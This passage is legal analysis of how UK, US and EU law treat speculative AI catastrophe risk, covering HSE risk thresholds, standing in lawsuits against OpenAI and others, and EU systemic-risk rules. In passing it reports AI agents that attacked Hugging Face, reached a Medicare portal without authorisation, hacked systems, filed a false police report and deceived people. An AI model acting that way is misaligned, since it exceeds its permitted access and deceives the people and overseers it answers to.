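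He gave two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk clearly isn't significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and do something about it. Both examples concern whether there is a risk worth regulating, so they belong to the first stage, although "significant" probably sets a higher bar than "real" does in *Porter*. The gap between the examples is also very large, since the second chance is a million times the first.

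The lower figure is a chance per drink, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. If 230 million Americans each drank five glasses a day, they would drink about 1.15 billion glasses, and roughly one person would die every day. Each person's yearly risk would be about 1.8 in a million. Stevens probably chose the number because it sounded negligible, but a lawyer who borrows it needs to state the unit, such as per drink or per person per year.

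### The Health and Safety Executive's figures

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out how Britain's Health and Safety Executive decides which risks are tolerable. It classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable if the people responsible keep them as low as is reasonably practicable, or broadly acceptable. For a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", the tolerable limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. A risk of 1 in a million a year or less is broadly acceptable.

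HSE uses a separate figure for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident killing 50 or more as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from the case of the industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk to nearby residents just tolerable after improvements.

None of these numbers defines what counts as a real risk. HSE calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense, and it follows the Science Museum case in treating a risk as a possibility of danger. Even when a risk is below 1 in a million, people must take reasonably practicable precautions. These ideas took shape in the nuclear industry, whose safety regulator, ONR, likewise describes its numerical targets as reference levels, not legal limits. Industry nevertheless relies heavily on such figures. *Risk tolerability targets;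 misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the results.

Gas safety shows that a low average risk may not settle whether a danger is acceptable. In the late 1990s the yearly chance that gas would kill a member of the public in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and their tenants faced a higher risk than the national average. In an AI case, a developer could not expect an acquittal just by proving that its model's risk to the average person was below 1 in a million. Nor would an estimate above 1 in 5,000 be enough on its own for a prosecutor to prove a real risk.

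### One forecast, two answers

Let *q* be the added chance of an epidemic each year, *D* the number of deaths and *N* the number of people who share the danger. If everybody is equally exposed, the added risk to each person is

*q* × *D* / *N* = 0.012 × 100,000 / 8,000,000,000

or 1.5 in 10 million a year. The added chance of the event itself is simply *q*, or 1.2%.

| Measure | Forecast increase | HSE's figure | Comparison |
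|---|---|---|---|
| One person's chance of death in a year | 1.5 in 10 million | 1 in a million (broadly acceptable) | About one-seventh |
| One person's chance of death in a year | 1.5 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 (limit for the public) | About 1/670 |
| Chance of the event in a year | 1.2% | 1 in 5,000 (50 or more deaths) | 60 times |

The company would show the jury the individual risk, and the prosecutor would show them the chance of the event. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the individual risk is averaged over everyone in the world, and 100,000 deaths among 8 billion people is only one in 80,000. Even if such an epidemic were certain to happen every year, each person's risk would be well below the limit for the public. The individual risk is useful for checking whether an activity is unfair to particular people, such as a family living beside a chemical plant, but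 it is a poor measure of a danger the whole world shares.

Each person's added risk also depends on how many people the epidemic kills. The forecast covers any epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, so 1.5 in 10 million is a minimum. The added risk would reach 1 in a million if the average death toll were about 670,000, and 1 in 10,000 if it were about 67 million.

The comparison with the 1-in-5,000 figure is also imperfect. The forecast is worldwide and depends on models having the assumed abilities, and the rise in the median may exaggerate how many experts expected a difference. HSE's figure is for a single major industrial activity, which can be a whole pipeline or railway line. HSE warns that its criteria may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and a global epidemic is even less like a refinery on the Thames than those are.

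A prosecution expert might object that 60 times is too low, since HSE's limit is for 50 deaths and the forecast is for at least 100,000. One simple way to extend the limit is to allow a tenth of the frequency for every tenfold increase in deaths. The limit for 100,000 deaths would then be 1 in 10 million a year, and the forecast increase would be 120,000 times as high. It would be unwise to put that number before a jury, because nobody at HSE was considering harm on this scale and the defence could easily make the calculation look ridiculous.

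### One developer's share

The London company is responsible for only part of a worldwide risk. The simplest calculation splits the rise equally, so if five developers had models with the necessary abilities, each would account for 0.24 percentage points, or 12 times HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000. A developer would fall below that figure only if its share were less than one-sixtieth, or about 1.7%. But an equal split makes no allowance for a developer with better safeguards than its rivals.

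Liability could also be divided by market share. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a woman to claim against several makers of a drug that had harmed her, in proportion to their sales, although she couldn't tell which of them had made the pills her mother took. That method suits identical pills better than AI models, because a popular model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may add less risk than an obscure one that answers them. It would be fairer to divide liability by each model's share of the dangerous requests that models answer. Developers hold most of that information, but nobody has it for copies of published weights running on private computers.

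The company would prefer to ask how much lower the risk would have been without its model. If a would-be attacker could have switched to an equally capable rival model, the risk might have been barely lower. But every developer could make the same argument, and together they could create a serious risk for which none of them was responsible. The Court of Appeal's worry about a race to the bottom applies here too.

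At the first stage, the prosecutor may not need to divide the risk between companies. Two companies can each expose people to the same danger, and HSE prosecuted both the operator and the designer of the Luton crossing on that basis. The prosecutor would still have to show that this model made a real addition to the risk. The size of that addition matters more at the second stage, when the company has to compare the risk with the cost of precautions.

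For its own analyses, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, and more for dangers that people particularly dread. The forecast rise amounts to at least 1,200 deaths a year on average, so a developer with a 5% share would account for 60 deaths a year, which HSE would value at £60 million. A safeguard that halved the developer's share would be worth £30 million a year, and to justify leaving it out, the company would have to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to that benefit. But these figures count deaths worldwide. If a court counted only deaths in Britain, which has less than 1% of the world's population, the same safeguard would be worth roughly £250,000 a year. No court has had to choose between those totals, and the choice could decide whether an expensive precaution was reasonably practicable.

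### If the stakes have no limit

A sceptic could object that multiplying probability by severity makes every frightening story material. Suppose somebody claims that a company's spell-checker could somehow lead to the death of everyone on Earth. At HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, an accident killing 50 people causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A disaster that killed all 8 billion of us would produce the same average if its yearly chance were only

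0.01 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 800 billion

No expert can tell a chance of 1 in 800 billion from no chance, so nobody could disprove the claim. Counting everyone who might otherwise have been born would lower the required chance even further. By this reasoning, the critics of the Large Hadron Collider should have won, since they also alleged that everyone would die.

The company could argue in the same way that its next model might discover the drug that stops a future plague, so a regulator who delayed the release would be risking billions of lives. When both sides can claim stakes this large, the calculation favours whichever side claims the larger ones.

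Some of HSE's language seems open to this objection. HSE says that it may concentrate on the consequences alone where they are particularly serious or the likelihood is very uncertain. But before it takes precautions against a poorly understood danger, it wants either evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis" pointing to serious harm. This requirement can be met, for example, by showing that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm could occur, tested by other experts where necessary. The spell-checker story does neither, and increasing the number of deaths in it would not change that.

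So there must be some minimum evidence of a risk before the size of the harm counts. Lord Reid's far-fetched possibilities fall short of that minimum, as did OSHA's assumption about low levels of benzene. The two lawsuits over the Sydney fire ended differently because the evidence differed, although the fire was equally serious in both. The wharf's owners lost the first because the judge found that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. Their own manager had let the welding continue, so proving that the danger was foreseeable might have put part of the blame on them, and in New South Wales at that time any share of the blame defeated a claim. The ships' owners did not have this problem, and they won the second lawsuit after presenting different evidence.

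Requiring a minimum probability before a risk counts has a drawback, because evidence of a new danger may not appear until the first disaster. But a regulator can meet that requirement without waiting for casualties. OSHA estimated the risk from benzene and adopted the limit of one part per million again in 1987. Stevens had said that the agency didn't need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. An AI regulator could build its case in the same way, with uplift trials, tests of how AI agents behave and an explanation of how each step toward the harm leads to the next.

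Misuse meets HSE's minimum threshold more easily than loss of control does, because it would add to a known danger. An allegation about loss of control would depend more on the theoretical explanation, supported by incidents such as the July runs. HSE can act on a plausible hypothesis because it is making policy, whereas a jury has to be sure.

Larger stakes can therefore justify acting on a smaller *a*, but they don't justify a criminal court in accepting a smaller *w*. Somebody funding research might reasonably accept one, because a 5% chance that the alarmed expert is right about how billions could die is worth spending a lot of money to investigate. But a criminal court is deciding whether to punish somebody, and a 95% chance that the danger never existed is a strong reason not to. A civil court that can order a company to stop without convicting it of anything has more room to act on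 a doubtful *w*.

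## Lawsuits that ask courts to act before a catastrophe

Plaintiffs in the United States have asked courts to stop AI developers before a catastrophe kills anyone. Federal judges dismissed two early complaints without deciding whether the danger was real. In 2026, state attorneys general and a group of nonprofits tried again in state courts, where the rules on who may sue are often looser.

| Case | Court | Order sought about AI models | Position in mid-November 2026 |
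|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt v OpenAI (2025) | Federal court, Hawaii | No OpenAI products in Hawaii until it has comprehensive safety measures | Dismissed with leave to amend; no reported ruling on the amended complaint |
| Florida v OpenAI and Sam Altman | State court, Highlands County | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards and approval | Motion pending |
| Eight states v OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Limits on self-improving models and, in Arkansas, on testing advanced ones | No reported ruling |
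| Four nonprofits v five developers | State court, San Francisco | No new models from any of the five | No reported ruling |

### Two federal dismissals

The plaintiffs in *Cousart v OpenAI* (2024) sued over the use of personal data to train ChatGPT, but they also warned in their complaint about AI's risks to humanity. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint, and the federal district court in Hawaii later quoted his reasons in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). He accepted that AI may well raise grave concerns for society, but said the plaintiffs were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", and thought that their complaint included policy grievances federal courts could not resolve.

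Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who had spent two years trying to get his state to regulate AI, sued OpenAI in May 2025 and represented himself. He alleged public nuisance, defective and negligent design, failure to warn, and breach of a Hawaiian constitutional doctrine that protects natural resources. His evidence included warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's leaders, and the company's decision that April to remove guardrails against misinformation. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he said he wanted a pause rather than a permanent ban, and that OpenAI could end the pause by adopting safety measures it had endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its resources to safety research.

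OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The court did not decide that point because it held on 17 September 2025 that Hunt lacked standing, as he had not shown an actual or imminent personal injury that the court could remedy.

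The Hawaii judge said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", a phrase from *Clapper v Amnesty International* (2013). In that case, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad, and the Supreme Court thought that their fear depended on too long a chain of possibilities. The Hawaii judge found the same fault in Hunt's complaint and italicised the words that showed it, in the claims that AI *could* disrupt professional jobs and *may* misrepresent Hawaiian culture.

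Hunt also hadn't shown that these harms would affect him differently from his neighbours, and his expertise in AI safety gave him no personal stake in the dispute. An order against OpenAI wouldn't have solved the problem either, because other companies with comparable systems could have kept operating in Hawaii.

The allegations the judge quoted concerned jobs, tourism, culture, misinformation, military infrastructure and inequality, and none was about mass death. Hunt had also cited warnings of extreme risk, but the judge mentioned these only as background and did not weigh them. The judge also remarked that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. A developer who cited *Hunt* as a finding that catastrophic risk is speculative would therefore be overstating the ruling.

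The judge let Hunt rewrite every claim except the one about natural resources, which can only be brought against public bodies. Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked again for an injunction, and on 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that OpenAI repeated its arguments that possible future harms were not an injury and that an order against one company would not remedy them. There is no public report of the judge's decision.

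### Whether a complaint about mass death would have done better

A complaint about mass death would have alleged a concrete injury, and probably a personal enough one, since the Supreme Court has accepted that an injury can count even if many people share it. The difficulty would have been showing that the injury was likely enough. The Court sometimes accepts a "substantial risk" in place of a certainly impending injury, but it has never said how large the risk has to be.

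This test requires a more likely harm than *Porter* does, but it is easier to meet at the start of a case. The American judge assumes at that stage that the claimant's factual allegations are true, and asks whether they show that injury is probable. An English prosecutor has to prove her facts to the criminal standard, but they only have to show a real possibility of harm. If everyone agreed that a model carried a 5% chance of mass death each year, the prosecutor would have shown a real risk, while the American claimant might still be unable to sue.

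Large membership groups have sometimes got round this problem. In 2006, before *Clapper*, a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule was only about 1 in 200,000, but the group had nearly 500,000 members. If we treat their risks as independent, the chance that at least one member would get cancer was about

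1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000 ≈ 92%

That reasoning wouldn't help a group worried about an AI catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster that harms everyone, the chance that it harms at least one member is also 1%, however many members the group has.

Federal judges still ask what an AI system has done rather than what it could do. In *Thele v Google*, decided in July 2026, users complained that Google had turned on its Gemini model in their email by default and that Gemini could have gathered sensitive information. Inside Class Actions explains that the complaint fell short because the users had to plausibly allege what Gemini actually did with their data.

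### How state courts change the first question

The federal standing rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which does not bind state courts. Hunt argued that decisions of the Hawaii Supreme Court gave standing to people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue. The federal judge answered that anyone suing in federal court must meet the stricter federal test. Hunt's claims were all under state law, so he could have brought them in a Hawaii state court and avoided this problem, though not necessarily OpenAI's other defences.

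State attorneys general have the further advantage of not having to show that they were personally injured, because legislatures commonly authorise them to enforce consumer protection law on the public's behalf.

Defendants often try to move such cases to federal court. OpenAI tried this with Florida's lawsuit, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court because the defendants had clearly failed to meet the requirements for federal jurisdiction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Even if the move succeeded, a company could not use the standing defence to end the case for good, because a federal court that finds it has no jurisdiction normally has to return the case to state court.

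The standing rule can also protect state lawsuits from federal interference. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) describes the federal government's suit to stop Hawaii from suing energy companies. The court dismissed the case, much as a court in Michigan had dismissed a similar one after finding that the government lacked standing. The Justice Department has since filed a similar case against Minnesota. A president who tried to block state lawsuits against AI developers might face the same obstacle.

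Private groups have a harder time suing than attorneys general, even in state court. Since 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law has required private claimants to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the threats from the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

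The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in 2023, when it held that the staff time the California Medical Association had spent responding to an insurer's policy on referrals could be enough. A year later, in a case about an abortion drug, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group cannot create standing by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. The nonprofits' allegation might therefore succeed in San Francisco Superior Court and fail in federal court. But the insurer's policy already existed, and the AI companies could argue that much of the nonprofits' work is about models that nobody has built. The nonprofits' best answer would be to show how much of their work was a response to incidents that had already happened.

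### Florida's motion and the eight states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors had read the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that OpenAI has denied responsibility for the shooting, calling ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use legitimately.

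On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrain OpenAI until the trial ended. The order would bar new models without independent approval and stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or marketing it as safe. Much of his evidence concerns children. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he cited research in which 33% of adolescent users had chosen to discuss serious matters with AI instead of real people.

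Uthmeier based his case for the restriction on new models on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and warnings from people at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, had said that he saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep those models under control. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI's leaders had in effect asked the government to "tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

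OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry, not one company. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Uthmeier may win part of what he wants without proving anything about a catastrophe. If OpenAI misled Florida's parents by calling ChatGPT safe, the natural remedy is an order to stop calling it safe, and perhaps to add a warning. An order to stop developing models goes much further. To justify it, he would probably have to rely on his claims about unfair practices, negligence or nuisance, and show that development itself endangers people in Florida.

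His claim that OpenAI conceals the dangers of its product is also in some tension with his evidence, which quotes its leaders describing the dangers of AI in public. He could answer that a speech to the Security Council does not warn parents whose children use ChatGPT. That is a good answer on deception about everyday harms, but a weaker one on catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's leaders have discussed publicly for years.

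Even if he wins a court order, it might do little to prevent a catastrophe. The statute he cites provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that such an injunction could control development elsewhere. A Florida court might keep a new model away from people in Florida, but an agent that escaped from a computer in another state could still harm them.

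On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), the main allegations are that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states also allege OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health.

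Loss of control is a smaller part of these complaints. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving agents, and that Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. News reports differ on how many states want to restrict self-improving models. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes that request to Arkansas alone. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) attributes it to the states generally, and adds that the allegations have not yet been proven in court. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

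### The nonprofits' case against five developers

The lawsuit that depends most heavily on catastrophic risk began on 12 November, when the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI business. According to Atkins (2026), the plaintiffs want to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control.

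The nonprofits allege that developing these models is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. A press release in the Orlando Advocate says that AI agents have hacked private companies, entered government databases and submitted a false police report, and that AI systems have "empowered terrorists". The nonprofits will need separate evidence for each of these allegations, since showing that agents broke into computer systems, for example, doesn't help to prove that a model helped a terrorist.

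CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits also claim the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* quotes passages in which the nonprofits call the models "black boxes" that even their makers do not fully understand. Meta declined to comment when the case was filed, and the other four companies did not immediately respond.

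Suing five companies partly answers the objection in *Hunt* that an order against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to continue. But a California court can't easily control developers in other countries, or stop people from running copies of models whose weights are already public. The defendants could argue that a freeze would give the lead to less careful companies. The nonprofits could reply that a court can act against the defendants even if it can't remove every source of the danger.

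### What the incidents and warnings add

The 2026 claimants can describe things that AI agents have done, whereas Hunt could allege only what AI might do. OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most important incidents. The company could hardly deny that the Hugging Face attack happened, so the parties would argue about what the attack means.

A past incident does not automatically justify an injunction against future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v Lyons* (1983), a motorist whom police had choked during a traffic stop asked for an injunction against the practice. The Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not an injunction, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. State courts do not have to follow *Lyons*, but they too generally require some reason to expect more harm before they grant an injunction.

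Several similar incidents in a few months are a good reason to expect more break-ins, but people stopped the agents each time. The incidents therefore support a court order to isolate agents during tests more strongly than an order to stop developing models.

The developers' warnings have a legal advantage over the surveys of AI researchers. American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, even though they would otherwise be hearsay. Uthmeier can use Altman's words against OpenAI without calling him as a witness, and could probably use its current chief scientist's too. The rule does not normally cover someone who had already left the company when he spoke, such as Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post Uthmeier also quotes. In the nonprofits' case, the rule would allow Altman's warnings as evidence against OpenAI but not against Google or Meta.

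Even if a court admits a statement as evidence, it must still decide what the statement proves. The nonprofits cite Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Altman added in the same sentence that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Hunt, who also relied on the remark, wrote that Altman was probably joking. The nonprofits also cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Amodei's statement is serious, but it covers AI as a whole, and a future could go really badly without mass death or any particular contribution from Claude.

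More recent and specific warnings are better evidence. Christiano warned of a near-term risk and said OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. At trial he would still have to defend that view against an opposing expert.

### Proving a nuisance and getting an injunction

A public nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with something everybody is entitled to, such as health or safety. States differ on whether the term covers making and selling a lawful product. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes even though they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products.

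The nonprofits would compare AI to lead paint and use the executives' warnings to show that the companies knew of the danger. The companies would reply that lead had already poisoned children, so nobody in the lead paint case had to guess whether the hazard existed.

A court can act against a nuisance that has not yet caused injury, as the Illinois courts did when they closed the Wilsonville landfill. The majority thought serious harm was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but worried that requiring such a high probability was too strict. He thought a court should require a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. His approach would help the nonprofits a good deal, but it comes from one judge's separate opinion in another state, and he was writing about chemicals already in the ground.

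The standard of proof also helps claimants, who in a civil trial normally have to show only that their account is more likely true than not. In the earlier notation, a judge who gave the alarmed experts a *w* of 60% could accept their explanation of how the harm would happen, but a criminal jury could not. If the judge followed Justice Ryan, a fairly small *a* might then be enough. If *w* were 20%, the claim should fail regardless of how many people might die.

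An injunction before trial requires less proof, because the judge only predicts who is likely to win. Ordinarily the claimant must also show that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Federal judges require this harm to be likely, not merely possible, which would be hard to show for a remote catastrophe. Uthmeier argues that he doesn't have to show such harm because Florida's statute expressly authorises injunctions. If he is right, he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of success. The nonprofits are private claimants and may not get the same treatment, so a California judge would probably weigh the harm they fear in the months before trial against the harm a freeze would do to the five companies and their customers.

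OpenAI's pause complicates that comparison, because the company could argue that there is no emergency now that it has stopped. Courts are generally wary of this argument, since a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again when the case is over, and OpenAI has said it intends to resume. It has also kept for itself the decision about when the safeguards are good enough, which Uthmeier wants to give to somebody independent.

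Judges may be reluctant to make that decision. OpenAI argued in *Hunt* that the court would have to balance competing interests across society, and California courts can decline unfair competition claims that would require them to decide complex questions of economic policy. To issue an order against new models, a court would have to define what counts as a new model, choose who approves one and specify what evidence the approver should require. A broader order would more closely resemble a licensing system that no legislature has passed.

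## What enforcement is left if the risk is judged speculative

If the judge at the London company's trial decides that the evidence could not properly support a conviction, she will rule that there is no case to answer. The prosecution then ends unless the Court of Appeal reverses her, as it reversed the trial judge in *EGS*. An American judge who thinks the danger speculative can refuse an injunction, or dismiss the claim for lack of standing, as in *Hunt*. None of these rulings means the model is safe. A prosecutor could still charge the company over a later model, and the American claimants could return with better evidence, but the company can carry on in the meantime.

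A prohibition notice works faster. It orders a business to stop an activity, and an inspector can serve one without a court's approval as soon as she believes the activity involves or will involve a risk of serious personal injury. But the company can appeal to an employment tribunal, and a 2018 ruling made those appeals easier to win.

### A notice that later evidence can undo

The UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) concerned the stairs to a helicopter deck. In April 2013 an inspector and three specialists visited one of Chevron's offshore installations. They thought corrosion had weakened the stairs and gratings so badly that somebody could fall through, so the inspector served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed, then sent the metal for testing. The expert's March 2014 report found that all of it passed the British Standard strength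 test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged with a fire axe while checking it for corrosion.

Lady Black, with the agreement of the other four judges, held that the tribunal must decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice, and can use evidence that came to light later. She rejected the inspector's argument that the tribunal should consider only what he knew, or should have known, at that time. If there was no risk, the tribunal will change or cancel the notice, "notwithstanding that the inspector was fully justified in serving the notice". Gunnyeon (2018) says in *HSE appeals* that before this ruling notices had been hard to overturn, even where a company could show that its employees had never been at risk.

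Inspectors still have a good deal of power after *Chevron*. An appeal doesn't suspend a prohibition notice unless the tribunal orders it, and breaking a notice is an offence even if the tribunal later cancels it. A prosecutor therefore has to prove only that the company continued the activity, not that the activity was dangerous. In *Chevron*, about eleven months passed between the inspection of the stairs and the expert's report. If an inspector ordered the London company to stop letting its agents use the open internet unsupervised, her notice might protect the public for most of a year before anyone settled whether the danger was real.

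The company might also find Chevron's defence hard to copy. Engineers can test a grating's strength against a published standard, but no comparable standard exists for a safe AI agent. Even 100 clean test runs would not rule out an agent that misbehaves in about 3% of runs. Later evidence could help the inspector as well as the company, because the tribunal considers all of it. The tribunal also uses the civil standard of proof, so it could uphold her notice even if a jury would have acquitted the company on the same evidence.

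She might avoid arguing about the danger. British regulations from 1999 require employers to make a suitable and sufficient assessment of the risks their business creates for other people. If the London company had never assessed what its agents could do, she could serve an improvement notice ordering it to do so. The company would reply that nobody has to assess a fanciful danger, but that would sound odd from a developer whose rivals all test for it. However, an appeal would automatically suspend the notice.

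### European powers that depend on a risk

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm to the public, the economy or society. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them.

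A case might begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the office an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". A simple majority of members is enough, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). On a panel of 60, 31 members could send an alert that the other 29 thought baseless. The panel can also send an alert because a model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk, without identifying a particular danger.

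An alert doesn't oblige the company to change anything, but it can lead the Commission to demand documents and evaluate the model. If that evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request mitigation measures, such as stronger safeguards. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 2026 regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, lets the company first respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

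A "substantiated" concern needs more than a bare fear but less than proof. The best guide to how much is enough is probably *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. In 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make some human medicines useless. Pfizer, the only company making virginiamycin, said nobody had proved this would happen. The Commission's own scientific committee had concluded there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug.

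The court upheld the ban. It said a precautionary measure can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. But the authorities could act before scientists had fully demonstrated the danger, as long as the data available at the time adequately supported it. They could also depart from their committee's conclusion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

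*Pfizer* and *Porter* both exclude imaginary dangers, but they treat scientific doubt differently. A jury has to be sure that the alarmed expert is right about how the harm could happen, and *w* is the probability that the expert is right. In *Pfizer*, scientists still disagreed about *w* because it was unclear whether resistance would pass from animals to people in a way that mattered, but the court let the authorities act. A Commission official might therefore use good uplift trials, or logs of agents deceiving people, to justify a request for mitigation even if that evidence would leave a jury unsure.

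The developer would answer that the Council was making a general rule about a feed additive, while the Commission would be acting against one company. A court might examine the evidence more closely for that reason. It is least clear when the Commission may use its most drastic power. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", but the paragraph on recall does not mention risk. The Commission could argue that it may therefore seek the recall of a model whose provider ignores its other duties. The developer would reply that a recall can hardly require less evidence than an extra safeguard does, and EU law's general requirement of proportionality would support that reply.

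The parties may never test these arguments, because a provider can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case without anyone proving that the model was dangerous.

### A presumption the developer has to rebut

The EU decides which models have systemic risk partly by how much computing went into training them. A model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a copy of the provision, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model can do anything dangerous. A common rule of thumb for the operations needed to train a language model is

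*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. If the London company's model has 500 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, *C* is about 4.5 × 10^25. The EU would presume that it has high-impact capabilities. The new American state laws would not cover it, because they start at 10^26.

The company can contest the classification under the European Commission's *Article 52* by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, those arguments should concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the company can't show that the model doesn't present these risks, the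 classification stands, according to the copy of the rule in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.3*.

This reverses the effect of an expert dispute. Suppose two equally convincing experts disagree about whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. The company would defeat a prosecution under section 3 because the jury could not be sure, but it would probably lose an argument over classification because it has not shown that the risk is absent.

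The company also loses much less. It has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it may still sell the model and has not been convicted of anything. Critics can fairly call training compute a crude measure, since a small model trained on dangerous biology could be worse than a large one without it, but the Commission can also designate smaller models with equivalent capabilities. The advantage of compute is that a company can calculate it before training begins, so it knows in advance which duties will apply.

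### What California's definition still decides

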